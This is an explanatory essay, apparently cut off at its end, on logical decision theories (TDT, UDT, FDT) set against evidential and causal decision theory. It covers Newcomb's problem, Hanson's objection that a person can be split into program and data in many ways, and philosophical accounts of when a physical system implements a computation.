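# Can a person be modelled as a decision procedure, and what counts as program and what as data?

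## What does it mean to treat a person as a decision procedure?

Decision theory studies what it is rational for someone with certain beliefs and aims to do when she cannot be sure how things will turn out. Most theories in the field compare the acts open to her. A small family of theories that took shape on the blog Less Wrong in 2009 instead treats her as carrying out a decision procedure, which is whatever takes her beliefs, aims and situation and yields a choice. On these theories, she should ask which result of that procedure would be best, bearing in mind that the same procedure may also be running elsewhere, such as in a close copy of her or in the head of somebody who predicts her well.

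### Acts, outcomes and expected utility

Decision theorists split a problem into acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the person can choose. A state is a part of the world that she doesn't choose but that affects how her act turns out. Together, the act and the state determine the outcome. For a homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance, the acts are buying and not buying, and the states are fire and no fire. That makes four outcomes, the worst of which is a burnt-out house and no payout.

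Utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome, and it need not track money. crazy88 and a co-author, in *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), give the case of someone with no money who can have a million dollars for certain or gamble on a 50% chance of three million. In money the gamble looks better, since half of three million is one and a half million. But suppose the first million would change her life far more than the next two, so that nothing has a utility of 0, one million a utility of 1000 and three million a utility of 1500. Weight each utility by its probability and add up. The certain million comes to 1 × 1000 = 1000, the gamble to 0.5 × 1500 + 0.5 × 0 = 750, and she should take the certain million. These weighted sums are expected utilities. In general:

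expected utility of an act = the sum, over all states, of (probability of the state, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

The two best-known decision theories interpret the words "given the act" differently. In evidential decision theory (EDT), they refer to ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely a state is once one learns that the person has done the act. In causal decision theory (CDT), the state's dependence on the act has to be causal and not merely evidential, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the two probabilities as P(s | a) and P(s | do(a)). The "do" means setting the act to *a*, letting its effects follow, and leaving everything else as it was.

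For most choices, the theories recommend the same act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that the theories agree whenever events correlate with a person's act only because the act causes them.

An act dominates another if it turns out better in every state. It is safe to choose the dominant act without considering probabilities only when the states don't depend on the act. In crazy88's example, a person wonders whether to steal a coat. She is better off with the coat whether the police charge her and she goes to jail or they don't and she stays free, so stealing dominates. But stealing may still be a foolish choice, because it makes a charge more likely. Everyone accepts that a *causal* link like this one makes dominance reasoning unsafe, but there is much less agreement about whether any other kind of link does.

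### Programs, data and functions

When someone enters 123 × 456 into a pocket calculator, it displays 56,088. The program is the part of the calculator we treat as a fixed rule, in this case its multiplication routine, and the data are the two numbers the rule works on. Similarly, a recipe is roughly like a program, with the ingredients as its data.

The function is more abstract. It is just the mapping from inputs to outputs, which here assigns each pair of numbers its product. Two calculators can compute the same function by different steps. A device that adds up 123 copies of 456 runs a different program from one that does long multiplication, but both show 56,088.

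An instance is one physical run of a program. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. Anyone who sees the answer on Mars knows what the display on Venus shows before light could travel between the planets. Two sealed letters known to have the same contents would allow the same inference. But someone could know the exact starting state of both calculators and still be unsure of the product because she hasn't done the multiplication. This uncertainty about what follows from facts she already has is called logical uncertainty. It applies to both calculators at once, so doing the multiplication would tell her what both displays show.

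A policy is a rule that specifies what to do for every possible input. For example, "take an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it" is a policy, while taking the umbrella on Tuesday is an act.

Applying this vocabulary to a chooser requires identifying the program and the data. Wei Dai, another contributor to Less Wrong, did so explicitly in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S and an input X containing all its memories and sense data. Its decision is an output Y. The question is then what follows if S, given X, returns Y rather than something else.

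### Playing against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the payoffs, in utility, are these, with the person's own payoff first and the other player's second:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Person defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player cares only about her own number. Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the person, in a separate room, with the same memories, aims and information. The two cannot communicate, and both know that they reason alike.

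A follower of CDT defects. Her choice has no effect on what happens in the other room, so she treats the probability that the copy cooperates, *q*, as fixed. Cooperating is worth 3*q* to her, and defecting is worth 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is worth more for every value of *q*, so it dominates. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

A follower of EDT treats her own choice as evidence of what the copy chose. She is certain that the copy has chosen as she does, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, and she cooperates. The copy need not be perfect. Let *r* be the probability that the two choose alike, whichever option she picks. Cooperating is then worth 3*r* and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*, so cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/7, about 71%.

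Each calculation is correct given its own assumptions. Nobody denies the agreement between the two rooms; the dispute is whether a player should take it into account when she weighs her options.

### Newcomb's problem

The same disagreement appears with a single player in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem sets the principle of dominance against that of maximising expected utility.

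A person faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if the prediction was that she would take only box B, and has left the box empty otherwise. Nothing anyone does now will change what is in box B.

A follower of EDT judges each choice by what it would reveal about box B. If we treat dollars as utility, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, because the box is then full with probability 0.99. If she takes both boxes, box B is full with probability 0.01, and the choice is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only box B.

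A follower of CDT takes both boxes. Box B is full with some probability *p* that her choice cannot affect, so taking only box B has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher. Since a good predictor can foresee this reasoning, she usually finds box B empty and gets only $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher David Lewis's 1979 result that the dilemma with a copy has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In their version of the dilemma, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the lone cooperator gets nothing. These are the four possible payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the copy in the role of the predictor. EDT therefore recommends cooperating, or taking one box, whenever the copy's choice or the predictor's forecast is more than 50.05% likely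 to match the agent's choice, a threshold low enough that an ordinary judge of character could serve as the predictor.

If taking one box makes people rich, why not simply adopt EDT? The usual answer is a case in which EDT seems to go wrong. Imagine that a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also, in 99% of cases, gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm at all. Someone who would enjoy smoking doesn't know whether she has the lesion. On the standard version of EDT she abstains, because smoking would be bad news about her arteries. But abstaining does nothing for her arteries, and she has given up a pleasure to avoid a piece of evidence. A follower of CDT smokes, sensibly. (There are refined versions of EDT on which she smokes as well, though Yudkowsky and Soares note that on those versions she also takes both boxes.)

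Causal decision theorists conclude that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. On their view, the one-boxer makes the same mistake as someone who abstains in the smoking lesion problem, but happens to meet a predictor who pays for it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the choice she expects, however it was reached, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the money. They also repeat Yudkowsky's earlier argument that the two problems differ. A follower of CDT would accept an offer, made well in advance, to bind herself to taking one box, because her promise would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to bind herself to not smoking, because that promise would do nothing about the cancer. This shows a real difference between the predictor and the lesion, but a causal decision theorist can accept it and still say that a promise comes too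 late once the box has been filled or left empty.

### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and others wanted a single rule under which a person takes one box, cooperates with her copy and smokes. Three versions appeared over eight years. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* groups theories of this kind as logical decision theories. Their common idea is that a person should choose as if she were determining the output of the procedure she runs, everywhere it runs.

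In the dilemma with the copy, the person reasons that she and her copy are working through the same procedure, with the same situation as input. The procedure must therefore give them both the same answer, just as 123 × 456 is the same number on Mars and on Venus. This rules out the two cells of the table where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the procedure outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 3, and if it outputs "defect", both defect and she gets 1. She prefers 3, so she cooperates.

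EDT leads to the same act here, but for a different reason, as the lesion case shows. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good predictor has, in effect, a working model of the person's decision procedure, so a different output from the procedure would have meant a different prediction. The lesion does not model the procedure, so the person's arteries would have been the same whatever the output. When she compares her options, she therefore considers the link with the predictor but ignores the link with the lesion, so she takes one box and smokes. In functional decision theory, the kind of link that counts is called subjunctive dependence.

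Nobody in this literature thinks that a signal passes between the rooms. The "as if" is still odd, because a procedure that in fact yields "cooperate" could not have yielded "defect" on the same input, so the person is comparing a possibility with an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities. They reply that a causal decision theorist in a deterministic world is hardly better off, since only one act was ever going to happen there too, and she must still imagine the others. The reply is fair, but it leaves the logical theories with one more thing to explain, because causal decision theorists can at least use a worked-out theory of causation.

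Yudkowsky summarised the first of the three, timeless decision theory (TDT), in one sentence in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted on 19 August 2009: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The sentence also covers every other instance and simulation of that computation. His long treatment, *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), presents the theory as an extension of existing work on causal networks and represents the decision itself as the output of a computation.

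Dai's post, which Yudkowsky's summary followed up, contained what people came to call updateless decision theory (UDT). On receiving an input X, Dai's algorithm looks for every place in the world where S runs on X, and picks the output that does best across all of them. The theory is called updateless because the algorithm doesn't discard possibilities that its observations rule out. In one of Dai's examples, someone with $100 learns that a fair coin has landed heads, and a stranger asks her for the $100. Had the coin landed tails, the stranger would have given her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay on heads. Once she has seen heads, paying seems only to lose her $100, but Dai's algorithm still counts the tails case. If the prediction is accurate, the output "pay" leaves her with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while the output "refuse" leaves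 her with $100 either way. So she pays, because she is assessing a rule for what to do on heads by its results across both ways the coin could have fallen.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in a 2017 paper, and Soares and Levinstein did so in a shorter conference paper that year. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT, and credit philosophers including Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier with related ideas. Under FDT, a person asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she selects a whole policy and then looks up what it prescribes for her situation, which brings FDT close to Dai's proposal.

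### The procedure a person runs

The logical theories assume there is such a thing as the procedure a person runs. This causes little trouble with an exact copy, which shares whatever part of the person we single out as her procedure. But if the copy is inexact, we have to know what must match for it to run the same procedure.

The founding texts differ on whether goals belong to the program or the data. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as a collection of rules and methods for taking beliefs and goals and selecting an action, which makes goals data. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats memories and sense data as input but writes the preferences into the program. If two people deliberate in exactly the same way but have different aims, then on Yudkowsky and Soares's account they run the same program on different data, and on Dai's they run different programs. Neither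 text argues for its choice, perhaps because someone designing a machine can put the preferences wherever she likes, but nobody designed the division in a person.

Three claims about persons and procedures are also easily confused. The weakest is that some procedure *describes* how a person behaves. If any rule is allowed, this is almost empty, because a long list pairing each situation with what she did in it would fit any record of choices. The claim becomes interesting when the rule is short and predicts choices that aren't yet on the list. A predictor in Newcomb's problem needs no more than such a rule, and might work from notes on scratch paper. Yudkowsky mentions in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that he ran some brief, ad hoc experiments over internet chat, in which TDT explained most respondents' pattern of choices better than CDT or EDT did, though he gives no figures.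 Even a careful version of the experiment would only be evidence about which rule fits people's choices.

A stronger claim is that a person literally *follows* a procedure, meaning that something in her carries out the steps and her choice results from them. Two people may always add up a restaurant bill correctly, one by rounding and adjusting and the other by column addition. The same description fits both people's answers, but they follow different procedures. People sometimes follow a procedure deliberately, as when a cook works from a recipe. Yudkowsky and Soares present their formulas as steps that a person could in principle go through one by one, but they also say that the full calculation would be intractable with realistic beliefs, so no living person decides by carrying it out. For nearly all real choices, then, the claim has to be about what happens in a person's brain, whether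 or not she is aware of it, and this is a question for psychology as much as for decision theory.

Logical decision theorists claim that a person *ought* to decide as if determining the output of a procedure. This belongs to what crazy88 and other writers call normative decision theory, the study of what an ideally rational agent would choose rather than what people actually do. No description of human beings is enough to establish the claim. A causal decision theorist can accept that her brain is a deterministic machine with an exact duplicate next door, and still maintain that she determines only what her own body does.

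The normative claim can stand, up to a point, without the claim that people literally follow procedures. The "as if" leaves room for someone who doubts that the brain stores a program the way a disk does, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about what sort of thing a computation is. But a person who wants to act on the advice has to work out what else in the world would have been different if her procedure had produced a different output, and she can't do that until she knows which procedure is hers. In October 2009, within two months of Yudkowsky's summary, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a physical object has no unique program.

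## Why is there more than one way to divide a person into program and data?

Hanson criticized Yudkowsky's advice to choose as though controlling the output of the computation one implements. He noticed that Yudkowsky's descriptions of timeless decision theory keep referring to "the computation" and "its input", as though a physical thing could be divided into these two parts in only one way. In his view it can be divided in an enormous number of ways, and different divisions may lead the person to different choices.

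### Hanson's argument

Step by step, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The advice tells a person to consider every instance of her program, so she can't apply it until she has separated her program from her data.
2. We can describe any physical object O as a program P running on data D, or O = ⟨P, D⟩ for short, and there are a great many pairs that will do.
3. Different pairs make different things count as instances of her program, and so can recommend different choices.
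4. Therefore the advice, as it stands, does not recommend any one choice.

Hanson supported the middle steps with two extreme cases. At one extreme, the laws of physics are the program and the arrangement of particles and fields is the data. A woman, her neighbour and her kettle then all run the same program on different data, and the advice might have her choose as if she controlled every physical object. At the other extreme, each distinct physical state is a program of its own, with no data. The woman then no longer runs the program she ran a second ago, when some of her atoms were elsewhere, and she should choose as if she controlled only her exact physical state. Hanson added that an astronomical range of other divisions lies between these extremes.

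He also concluded that nobody can reason about what to do by referring to the program she runs, which is a stronger claim than step 4. To get there from the four steps, he also needs the claim that nothing singles out one of the pairs as the right one.

Hanson did not prove that there are so many divisions, but mathematicians had done so in the 1930s, when they worked out what it means to compute something. They found general ways to turn a program into data and to turn data into part of a program.

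### Turning a program into data

In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1936) described an imaginary machine that works along a paper tape one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol on the current square. It specifies what to print, whether to move left, move right or stay put, and which state to enter next. The table is the program, and the symbols already on the tape are the data.

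Turing then showed how to write any such table as a single whole number. He wrote each rule using seven characters and replaced each character with a digit from 1 to 7. One of his example machines has four rules and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each figure. Its table becomes the 47-digit number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

A machine's rules can be written as a number on a tape, so they can be another machine's data. Turing designed a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine and prints whatever that machine would have printed. On its own tape, it keeps a record of what the other machine would be doing. At each step it reads the latest entry, finds the rule that matches the state and symbol there, and uses that rule to work out and write the next entry. Turing led up to the idea by imagining a machine that keeps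 such a record for one particular machine, whose rules are written inside it. If someone can replace those rules with another machine's, the recording machine is already close to universal.

If we give the universal machine the 47-digit number, it prints the same endless alternation of 0 and 1. But the four rules, which used to be the program, are now data, and the program is the universal machine's own table.

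The logician Martin Davis (2013), in *Universality is Ubiquitous*, concludes that the separateness of machine, program and data is an illusion. Before Turing, he writes, people supposed that the machine was a physical object, the program a plan for the calculation, and the data the numbers that went in. But a single Turing machine can be all three. We first picture it as hardware, its code then serves as a program for the universal machine, and the universal machine handles that code like any other string of symbols. Programmers rely on this every day. An online programming textbook from Source Academy discusses an evaluator, a program that runs other programs. When a user types "x * x" as a program for squaring a number, the evaluator handles those same characters as a string to take apart according to fixed rules.

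"Illusion" may be too strong, though. The universal machine has its own table of rules, which is not on its tape. Once we have settled which machine we are describing, there is a sharp line between its rules and the data it applies them to. The universal machine shows that we can draw the line somewhere else and get the same output.

Turing even showed how to move a person's state of mind onto paper. By "computer" he meant somebody calculating with pencil and paper, whose next move depends on the symbols she is looking at and on her "state of mind". He observed that she can always stop and forget about the work, as long as she leaves a note explaining how to continue. Suppose she does this after every step. Each note has to tell her how to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then completely determine how far the calculation has got, so the note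 replaces her state of mind. She only needs to keep the ability to follow a note.

Turing wanted to show that a machine could do the work of a human calculator and wasn't concerned with how people make decisions. He assumed that only a finite number of states of mind matter, which is plausible for long multiplication but much less obvious when someone is deciding whom to trust. Still, his example has the feature Hanson needed, because it turns part of what we would naturally call the person's program into data without changing the answer to the sum.

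### Turning data into part of a program

The move in the other direction rests on a result by the logician Stephen Kleene called the s-m-n theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets it out in terms of a numbered list of all possible programs. Let {*i*}(*x*, *y*) stand for the result of running program number *i* on the inputs *x* and *y*. For two inputs, the theorem says that there is a computable function *s* such that, for every *i*, *x* and *y*:

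{*s*(*i*, *x*)}(*y*) = {*i*}(*x*, *y*)

(Some programs run for ever on some inputs. The equals sign means that either both sides finish with the same answer or neither side finishes.)

The program on the right needs two inputs, while the one on the left needs only *y*, because the value of *x* is now part of its instructions. The function *s* finds the left-hand program's number by a routine procedure that is guaranteed to finish. For example, the pocket calculator's multiplication program turns 123 and 456 into 56,088. If we build in the 123, we get a program that multiplies by 123 and needs only the 456 to give the same result. The full theorem covers any number of inputs, with *m* built in and *n* left over, which is where its name comes from.

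The universal machine has an equally short formula. There is a partial computable function *U* ("partial" because it has no value where program *i* would run for ever on *x*) such that, for every program *i* and input *x*:

*U*(*i*, *x*) = {*i*}(*x*)

Here the program number *i* has become an ordinary input.

With these two formulas, we can generate many divisions from one. If we have described a person as a program with ten separate inputs, we can build any selection of the ten into the program and leave the rest as data, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 divisions. With 300 inputs the number of divisions has 91 digits, so Hanson's word "astronomical" is no exaggeration. We can also give each of the resulting programs to a universal machine and count the whole program as data.

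Both results, however, are about functions on whole numbers, and a person isn't one. The theorems start from a given program and its inputs, so they don't show how to find that first program in a living body. Whether the physical facts about a brain determine any program is a separate dispute. If they do, or if we stipulate a program, the other divisions follow. Hanson's extremes match the two theorems only loosely. Treating physics as the program and everything particular to the person as data is a little like using a universal machine, though a universal machine reads a description of what it simulates and the laws of physics don't. Treating the person's exact state as the program is like building every input into a program, so that no inputs are left.

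### One umbrella, four programs

A small example shows the effect of moving the line between program and data. Ruth is about to leave the house and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. She rates the inconvenience of carrying it at 3 and of getting caught in the rain without it at 10. If the chance of rain is *r*, the average inconvenience of leaving the umbrella behind is 10*r*, so she should take it when 10*r* is more than 3, which means when *r* is above 0.3. Her rule is to take the umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds a threshold *t*, with *t* = 0.3. This morning's forecast gives a 0.6 chance of rain.

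Here are four ways to divide Ruth into program and data:

| Version | Program | Data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input | Take it if *r* > *t*, otherwise leave it | *t* = 0.3, *r* = 0.6 | Take it |
| Built-in threshold | Take it if *r* > 0.3, otherwise leave it | *r* = 0.6 | Take it |
| Constant | Take it | None | Take it |
| Interpreter | Carry out whatever instructions are supplied | The text of the two-input rule, *t* = 0.3, *r* = 0.6 | Take it |

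The s-m-n theorem lets us convert the two-input version into the one with the built-in threshold, and that one into the constant. The interpreter is a universal machine with Ruth's rule on its tape. All four versions have Ruth take the umbrella this morning, so watching her leave the house wouldn't distinguish them.

The divisions give different answers about who else runs Ruth's program. Omar has the same threshold as Ruth but lives in a drier town, where the forecast is 0.2, so he leaves his umbrella at home. Ines lives on Ruth's street and sees the same forecast, but she minds carrying things more, so her threshold is 0.5. Like Ruth, she takes her umbrella. Paul doesn't use the rule at all. He takes an umbrella every Monday whatever the forecast, and today is a Monday.

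| | Threshold | Forecast | Choice | Same program as Ruth? Two-input | Built-in threshold | Constant | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.3 | 0.2 | Leave it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ines | 0.5 | 0.6 | Take it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paul | None | Ignored | Take it | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each column groups Ruth with a different set of people. In the two-input version, she has the same program as everyone who compares a forecast with a threshold, including Ines and Omar. If we build the threshold into the program, she still shares it with Omar but not with Ines. In the constant version, she no longer shares a program with Omar, but she does share one with Paul, whose reasons have nothing to do with the weather. In the interpreter version, she shares a program with everyone whose rule could be written down.

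The threshold reflects Ruth's aims because it depends on how much she minds carrying the umbrella and how much she minds getting wet. The founding texts therefore differ in the same way as the two-input version and the version with the threshold built in. Yudkowsky and Soares treat goals as data, so Ruth and Ines run the same program, whereas Dai writes the preferences into the program, so they run different ones. The s-m-n theorem gives a mechanical way to convert Yudkowsky and Soares's kind of program into Dai's, so a designer loses nothing by switching. But the choice matters to anyone asking whether Ruth and Ines run the same program.

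The theorem also lets us build in the forecast and leave the threshold as data. Ruth's program would then be "take it if 0.6 > *t*", which she shares with Ines but not with Omar. In the formula, *x* and *y* are both just inputs, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one division over the other. Most people would still find this one perverse, and that seems sensible, because the forecast is news that reached Ruth this morning, while her dislike of getting wet is a lasting fact about her.

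Even after we have settled what counts as data, "the same program" might mean the same instructions or merely the same function. If we mechanically build in both of Ruth's numbers, we get the program "take it if 0.6 > 0.3". For Ines we get "take it if 0.6 > 0.5". These are different instructions that always give the same result, and I have counted them as one program only by shortening both to "take it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that every computable function has infinitely many programs, because we can always pad a program with pointless steps, such as adding a number and then subtracting it. Turing made the same point by giving his machine that prints 0 and 1 a spare rule for a situation that never arises. A person looking for other instances of her program therefore has to decide whether they must share its instructions or only its function.

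### How far the argument reaches

The mathematics puts the second step of Hanson's argument beyond serious doubt for anything we can describe as running a program, but it doesn't show that all the divisions are equally good. If the forecast had been 0.1, Ruth would have left the umbrella at home. The two-input version, the built-in threshold and the interpreter all give this answer. The constant version doesn't take a forecast as input. Either it gives "take it" again, which is wrong, or we follow Hanson's extreme case and say that a Ruth who had read a different forecast would have been in a different state and so a different program, in which case it gives no answer. Someone who wanted to predict Ruth's behaviour next week would have good reason to prefer one of the other versions.

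Engineers have had this kind of freedom since the first electronic computers. Davis quotes a 1946 text in which John von Neumann and colleagues say it is easy to see, in purely logical terms, that some codes can control any sequence of operations. They say the choice between codes depends on practical considerations: how simple the equipment can be, how clearly the code applies to the problems that matter, and how fast the machine handles them. Von Neumann mainly wanted to do numerical calculations, and the organisation of his EDVAC reflected this. Turing wanted his ACE for other tasks as well, such as chess, so he left arithmetic to the software. He complained about the American tradition of "solving one's difficulties by means of much equipment rather than by thought" when someone proposed changing the ACE along von Neumann's lines.

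Both men could have put multiplication on either side of the line, and each had a reason for his choice. So a choice among many possible divisions need not be arbitrary. This is harder to apply to Ruth, because the engineers' reasons came from what they wanted their machines to do, and nobody built Ruth for a purpose. Predicting her may also call for a different division from advising her.

The third step, that different divisions can recommend different choices, is true as Hanson put it, but they don't always do so. In the umbrella case, the division doesn't affect what Ruth should do. Whether she gets wet doesn't depend on what Omar, Ines or Paul decide, so she doesn't need to know which of them runs her program. The division also doesn't matter when the only other party is an exact copy of her in the same situation, because the copy shares her program under every division. It starts to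 matter when her outcome depends on someone who only partly resembles her, as in a prisoner's dilemma against Ines.

Those cases are common, since everyone Ruth will ever deal with resembles her only in part. Hanson's objection therefore leaves the logical decision theories with a real problem, though it doesn't show that they can't solve it. In the discussion under his post, he said that the right division rarely seemed obvious to him, and asked what part of him was program, what part was data, and whether there were any constraints on which divisions are acceptable. The theorems of Turing and Kleene don't provide such constraints, so any that exist must come from facts about people or from the purpose of a decision theory.

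## When do two physical systems run the same program?

Hanson's argument about the many ways of dividing a person assumes that the person runs some program. But Ruth's brain contains cells that send electrical pulses to one another, and a neuroscientist could describe every pulse without mentioning thresholds, the chance of rain or umbrellas. If these pulses carry out Ruth's rule, rather than some other rule or none, something must make that true. Without knowing what that is, we can't tell whether anyone else's brain carries out the same rule.

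Philosophers use "implementation" for the relation between a physical process and the computation it carries out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* introduces the problem by asking what a calculator has that a rock lacks. The difference must be more than that a computer program can model the calculator's behaviour, because scientists also model rivers and planetary systems, and that doesn't show that a river computes anything.

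### The simple mapping account

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an influential answer in the 1960s, now known as the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if there is a mapping *f* from its physical states to the computation's states such that, whenever the system goes from physical state *p* to physical state *q*, the computation goes from state *f*(*p*) to state *f*(*q*).

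A physical object has far more states than a typical computation, so the matching has to group many of them together. *Computation in Context* (2024) begins its statement of the simple mapping account by grouping microphysical states into types. An engineer does the same when she counts every voltage in one range as a 1 and every voltage in a lower range as a 0. Her grouping is sensible, but the account doesn't require groupings to be sensible, and Putnam himself later showed how much trouble this causes.

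### Reading a program into a rock

In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited list of states and a rule for which state follows which. His example has two states, A and B, and simply alternates between them. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

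1. Split the time into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Collect all the physical states the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection s₁. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s₇. Putnam holds that outside radiation and gravity keep changing an ordinary object, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice and the collections don't overlap.
3. Say that the rock is in state A whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state B whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.

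| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical states | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has now gone through ABABABA, just as the machine would. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. We list the states the machine would go through, in order, and assign each one to the rock's physical state at that time. John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a much less detailed argument.

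This would ruin the logical decision theories. We could label one minute of the rock's morning "reads the forecast", the next "compares it with 0.3" and the next "takes the umbrella". If those labels were enough for the rock to run Ruth's procedure, every rock and kettle on Earth would be running her procedure and everyone else's.

### The steps that never happened

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only a trace, the states a machine goes through on one run. The machine's rules also cover what it would do in other circumstances.

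The rock differs from a real machine in two ways. First, its changes aren't reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have cooled into a state that belongs to none of the seven collections. A real machine in state A goes to state B however it came to be in A. Second, nothing in the rock corresponds to the rules for states the machine never enters. Suppose the automaton also has states C and D, which lead to each other. It would have alternated between them if it had started in C, but Putnam's labels cover only what actually happened. Chalmers therefore requires *every* transition in the machine's rules to have a physical counterpart, including those that don't occur on a particular run.

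This feature made the constant version of Ruth's program seem wrong. She would have left the umbrella at home if the forecast had been 0.1, and no labelling of the rock's states this morning reflects that.

Chalmers goes on to show that an object can meet his requirement rather cheaply. Take anything that contains a clock, which ticks through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. A few marks on a rock could serve as the dial. Then label the combinations like this:

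| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the object alternates between A and B. If the dial had been set to 2, the object would have alternated between C and D. The object now reliably follows all four rules, including the two it never uses, and a dial with more positions would work for a bigger machine. So requiring an object to follow the unused rules as well is not enough by itself to rule out silly implementations, at least for machines without inputs.

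According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers therefore also requires a system to have a separate physical part for each part of the computation. For Ruth, one part of her brain would have to carry the forecast and another the threshold, and altering either one alone would have to affect her choice according to the rule. The labels on the clock and dial don't meet this condition, because each applies to the whole object.

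Anderson and Piccinini proposed a different restriction in 2024. On their account, knowing a system's exact physical state should reveal no more about the course of the computation than knowing only that state's label. A rock warming in the sun fails this test because its temperature shows whether it has reached the first A or the third, which the label does not show. The clock and dial seem to fail for the same reason.

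Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, denies that unused transitions matter. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run. He is arguing against the idea that a brain's psychological states could be the functional states of a computer, and in that context it is reasonable to wonder how a step that never happens could affect what someone is feeling now. But the unused steps are essential in decision theory, because a person weighing two options is asking what would follow from each, and she will take only one. A process that shares only the trace of her deliberation would not have gone differently if she had decided differently, so she has no reason to take it into account.

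### One device, eight logic gates

The restrictions deal with the rock fairly well. They are much less help with a device that really does respond to its inputs.

The physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, describes a box with a knob, a switch and a pointer. The knob can be at *a* or *b*, the switch at *c* or *d*, and the pointer at *x* or *y*. The pointer moves to *y* when the knob is at *b* and the switch is at *c*, and otherwise it stays at *x*. To treat the box as a logic gate, we have to decide which position of each part means "true". There are two choices for each of the three parts, so there are eight ways to do it, and each gives a different gate. Here are four of them:

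| Knob: "true" is | Switch: "true" is | Pointer: "true" is | The pointer shows "true" when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | *c* | *y* | both inputs are true (AND) |
| *b* | *c* | *x* | at least one input is false (NAND) |
| *a* | *d* | *x* | at least one input is true (OR) |
| *a* | *d* | *y* | both inputs are false (NOR) |

Every row satisfies Chalmers's conditions as described above, because the box behaves reliably for all four combinations of inputs and each input and output has its own physical part. The physical facts settle how the pointer moves, but not which of the eight functions the box computes. Stoica argues that opening the box and finding two push-buttons wired in series with a light bulb wouldn't show that it is an AND gate, because "true" could just as well stand for "the button is off".

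One response is the semantic account of computation, defended by Oron Shagrir and others, which says that computation is the processing of representations. On this account, the box is an AND gate if the positions of its knob and switch represent the right things. This works well enough for a device that somebody built and uses. For Ruth, though, it replaces the question of which program her brain runs with the question of what her brain cells represent, which is no easier to answer.

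### MacAskill's calculators

One objection to FDT in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) relies on this kind of ambiguity. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it displays a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and omits it wherever ours does. For 123 × 456, our calculator shows 56,088 and the foreign one shows −56,088.

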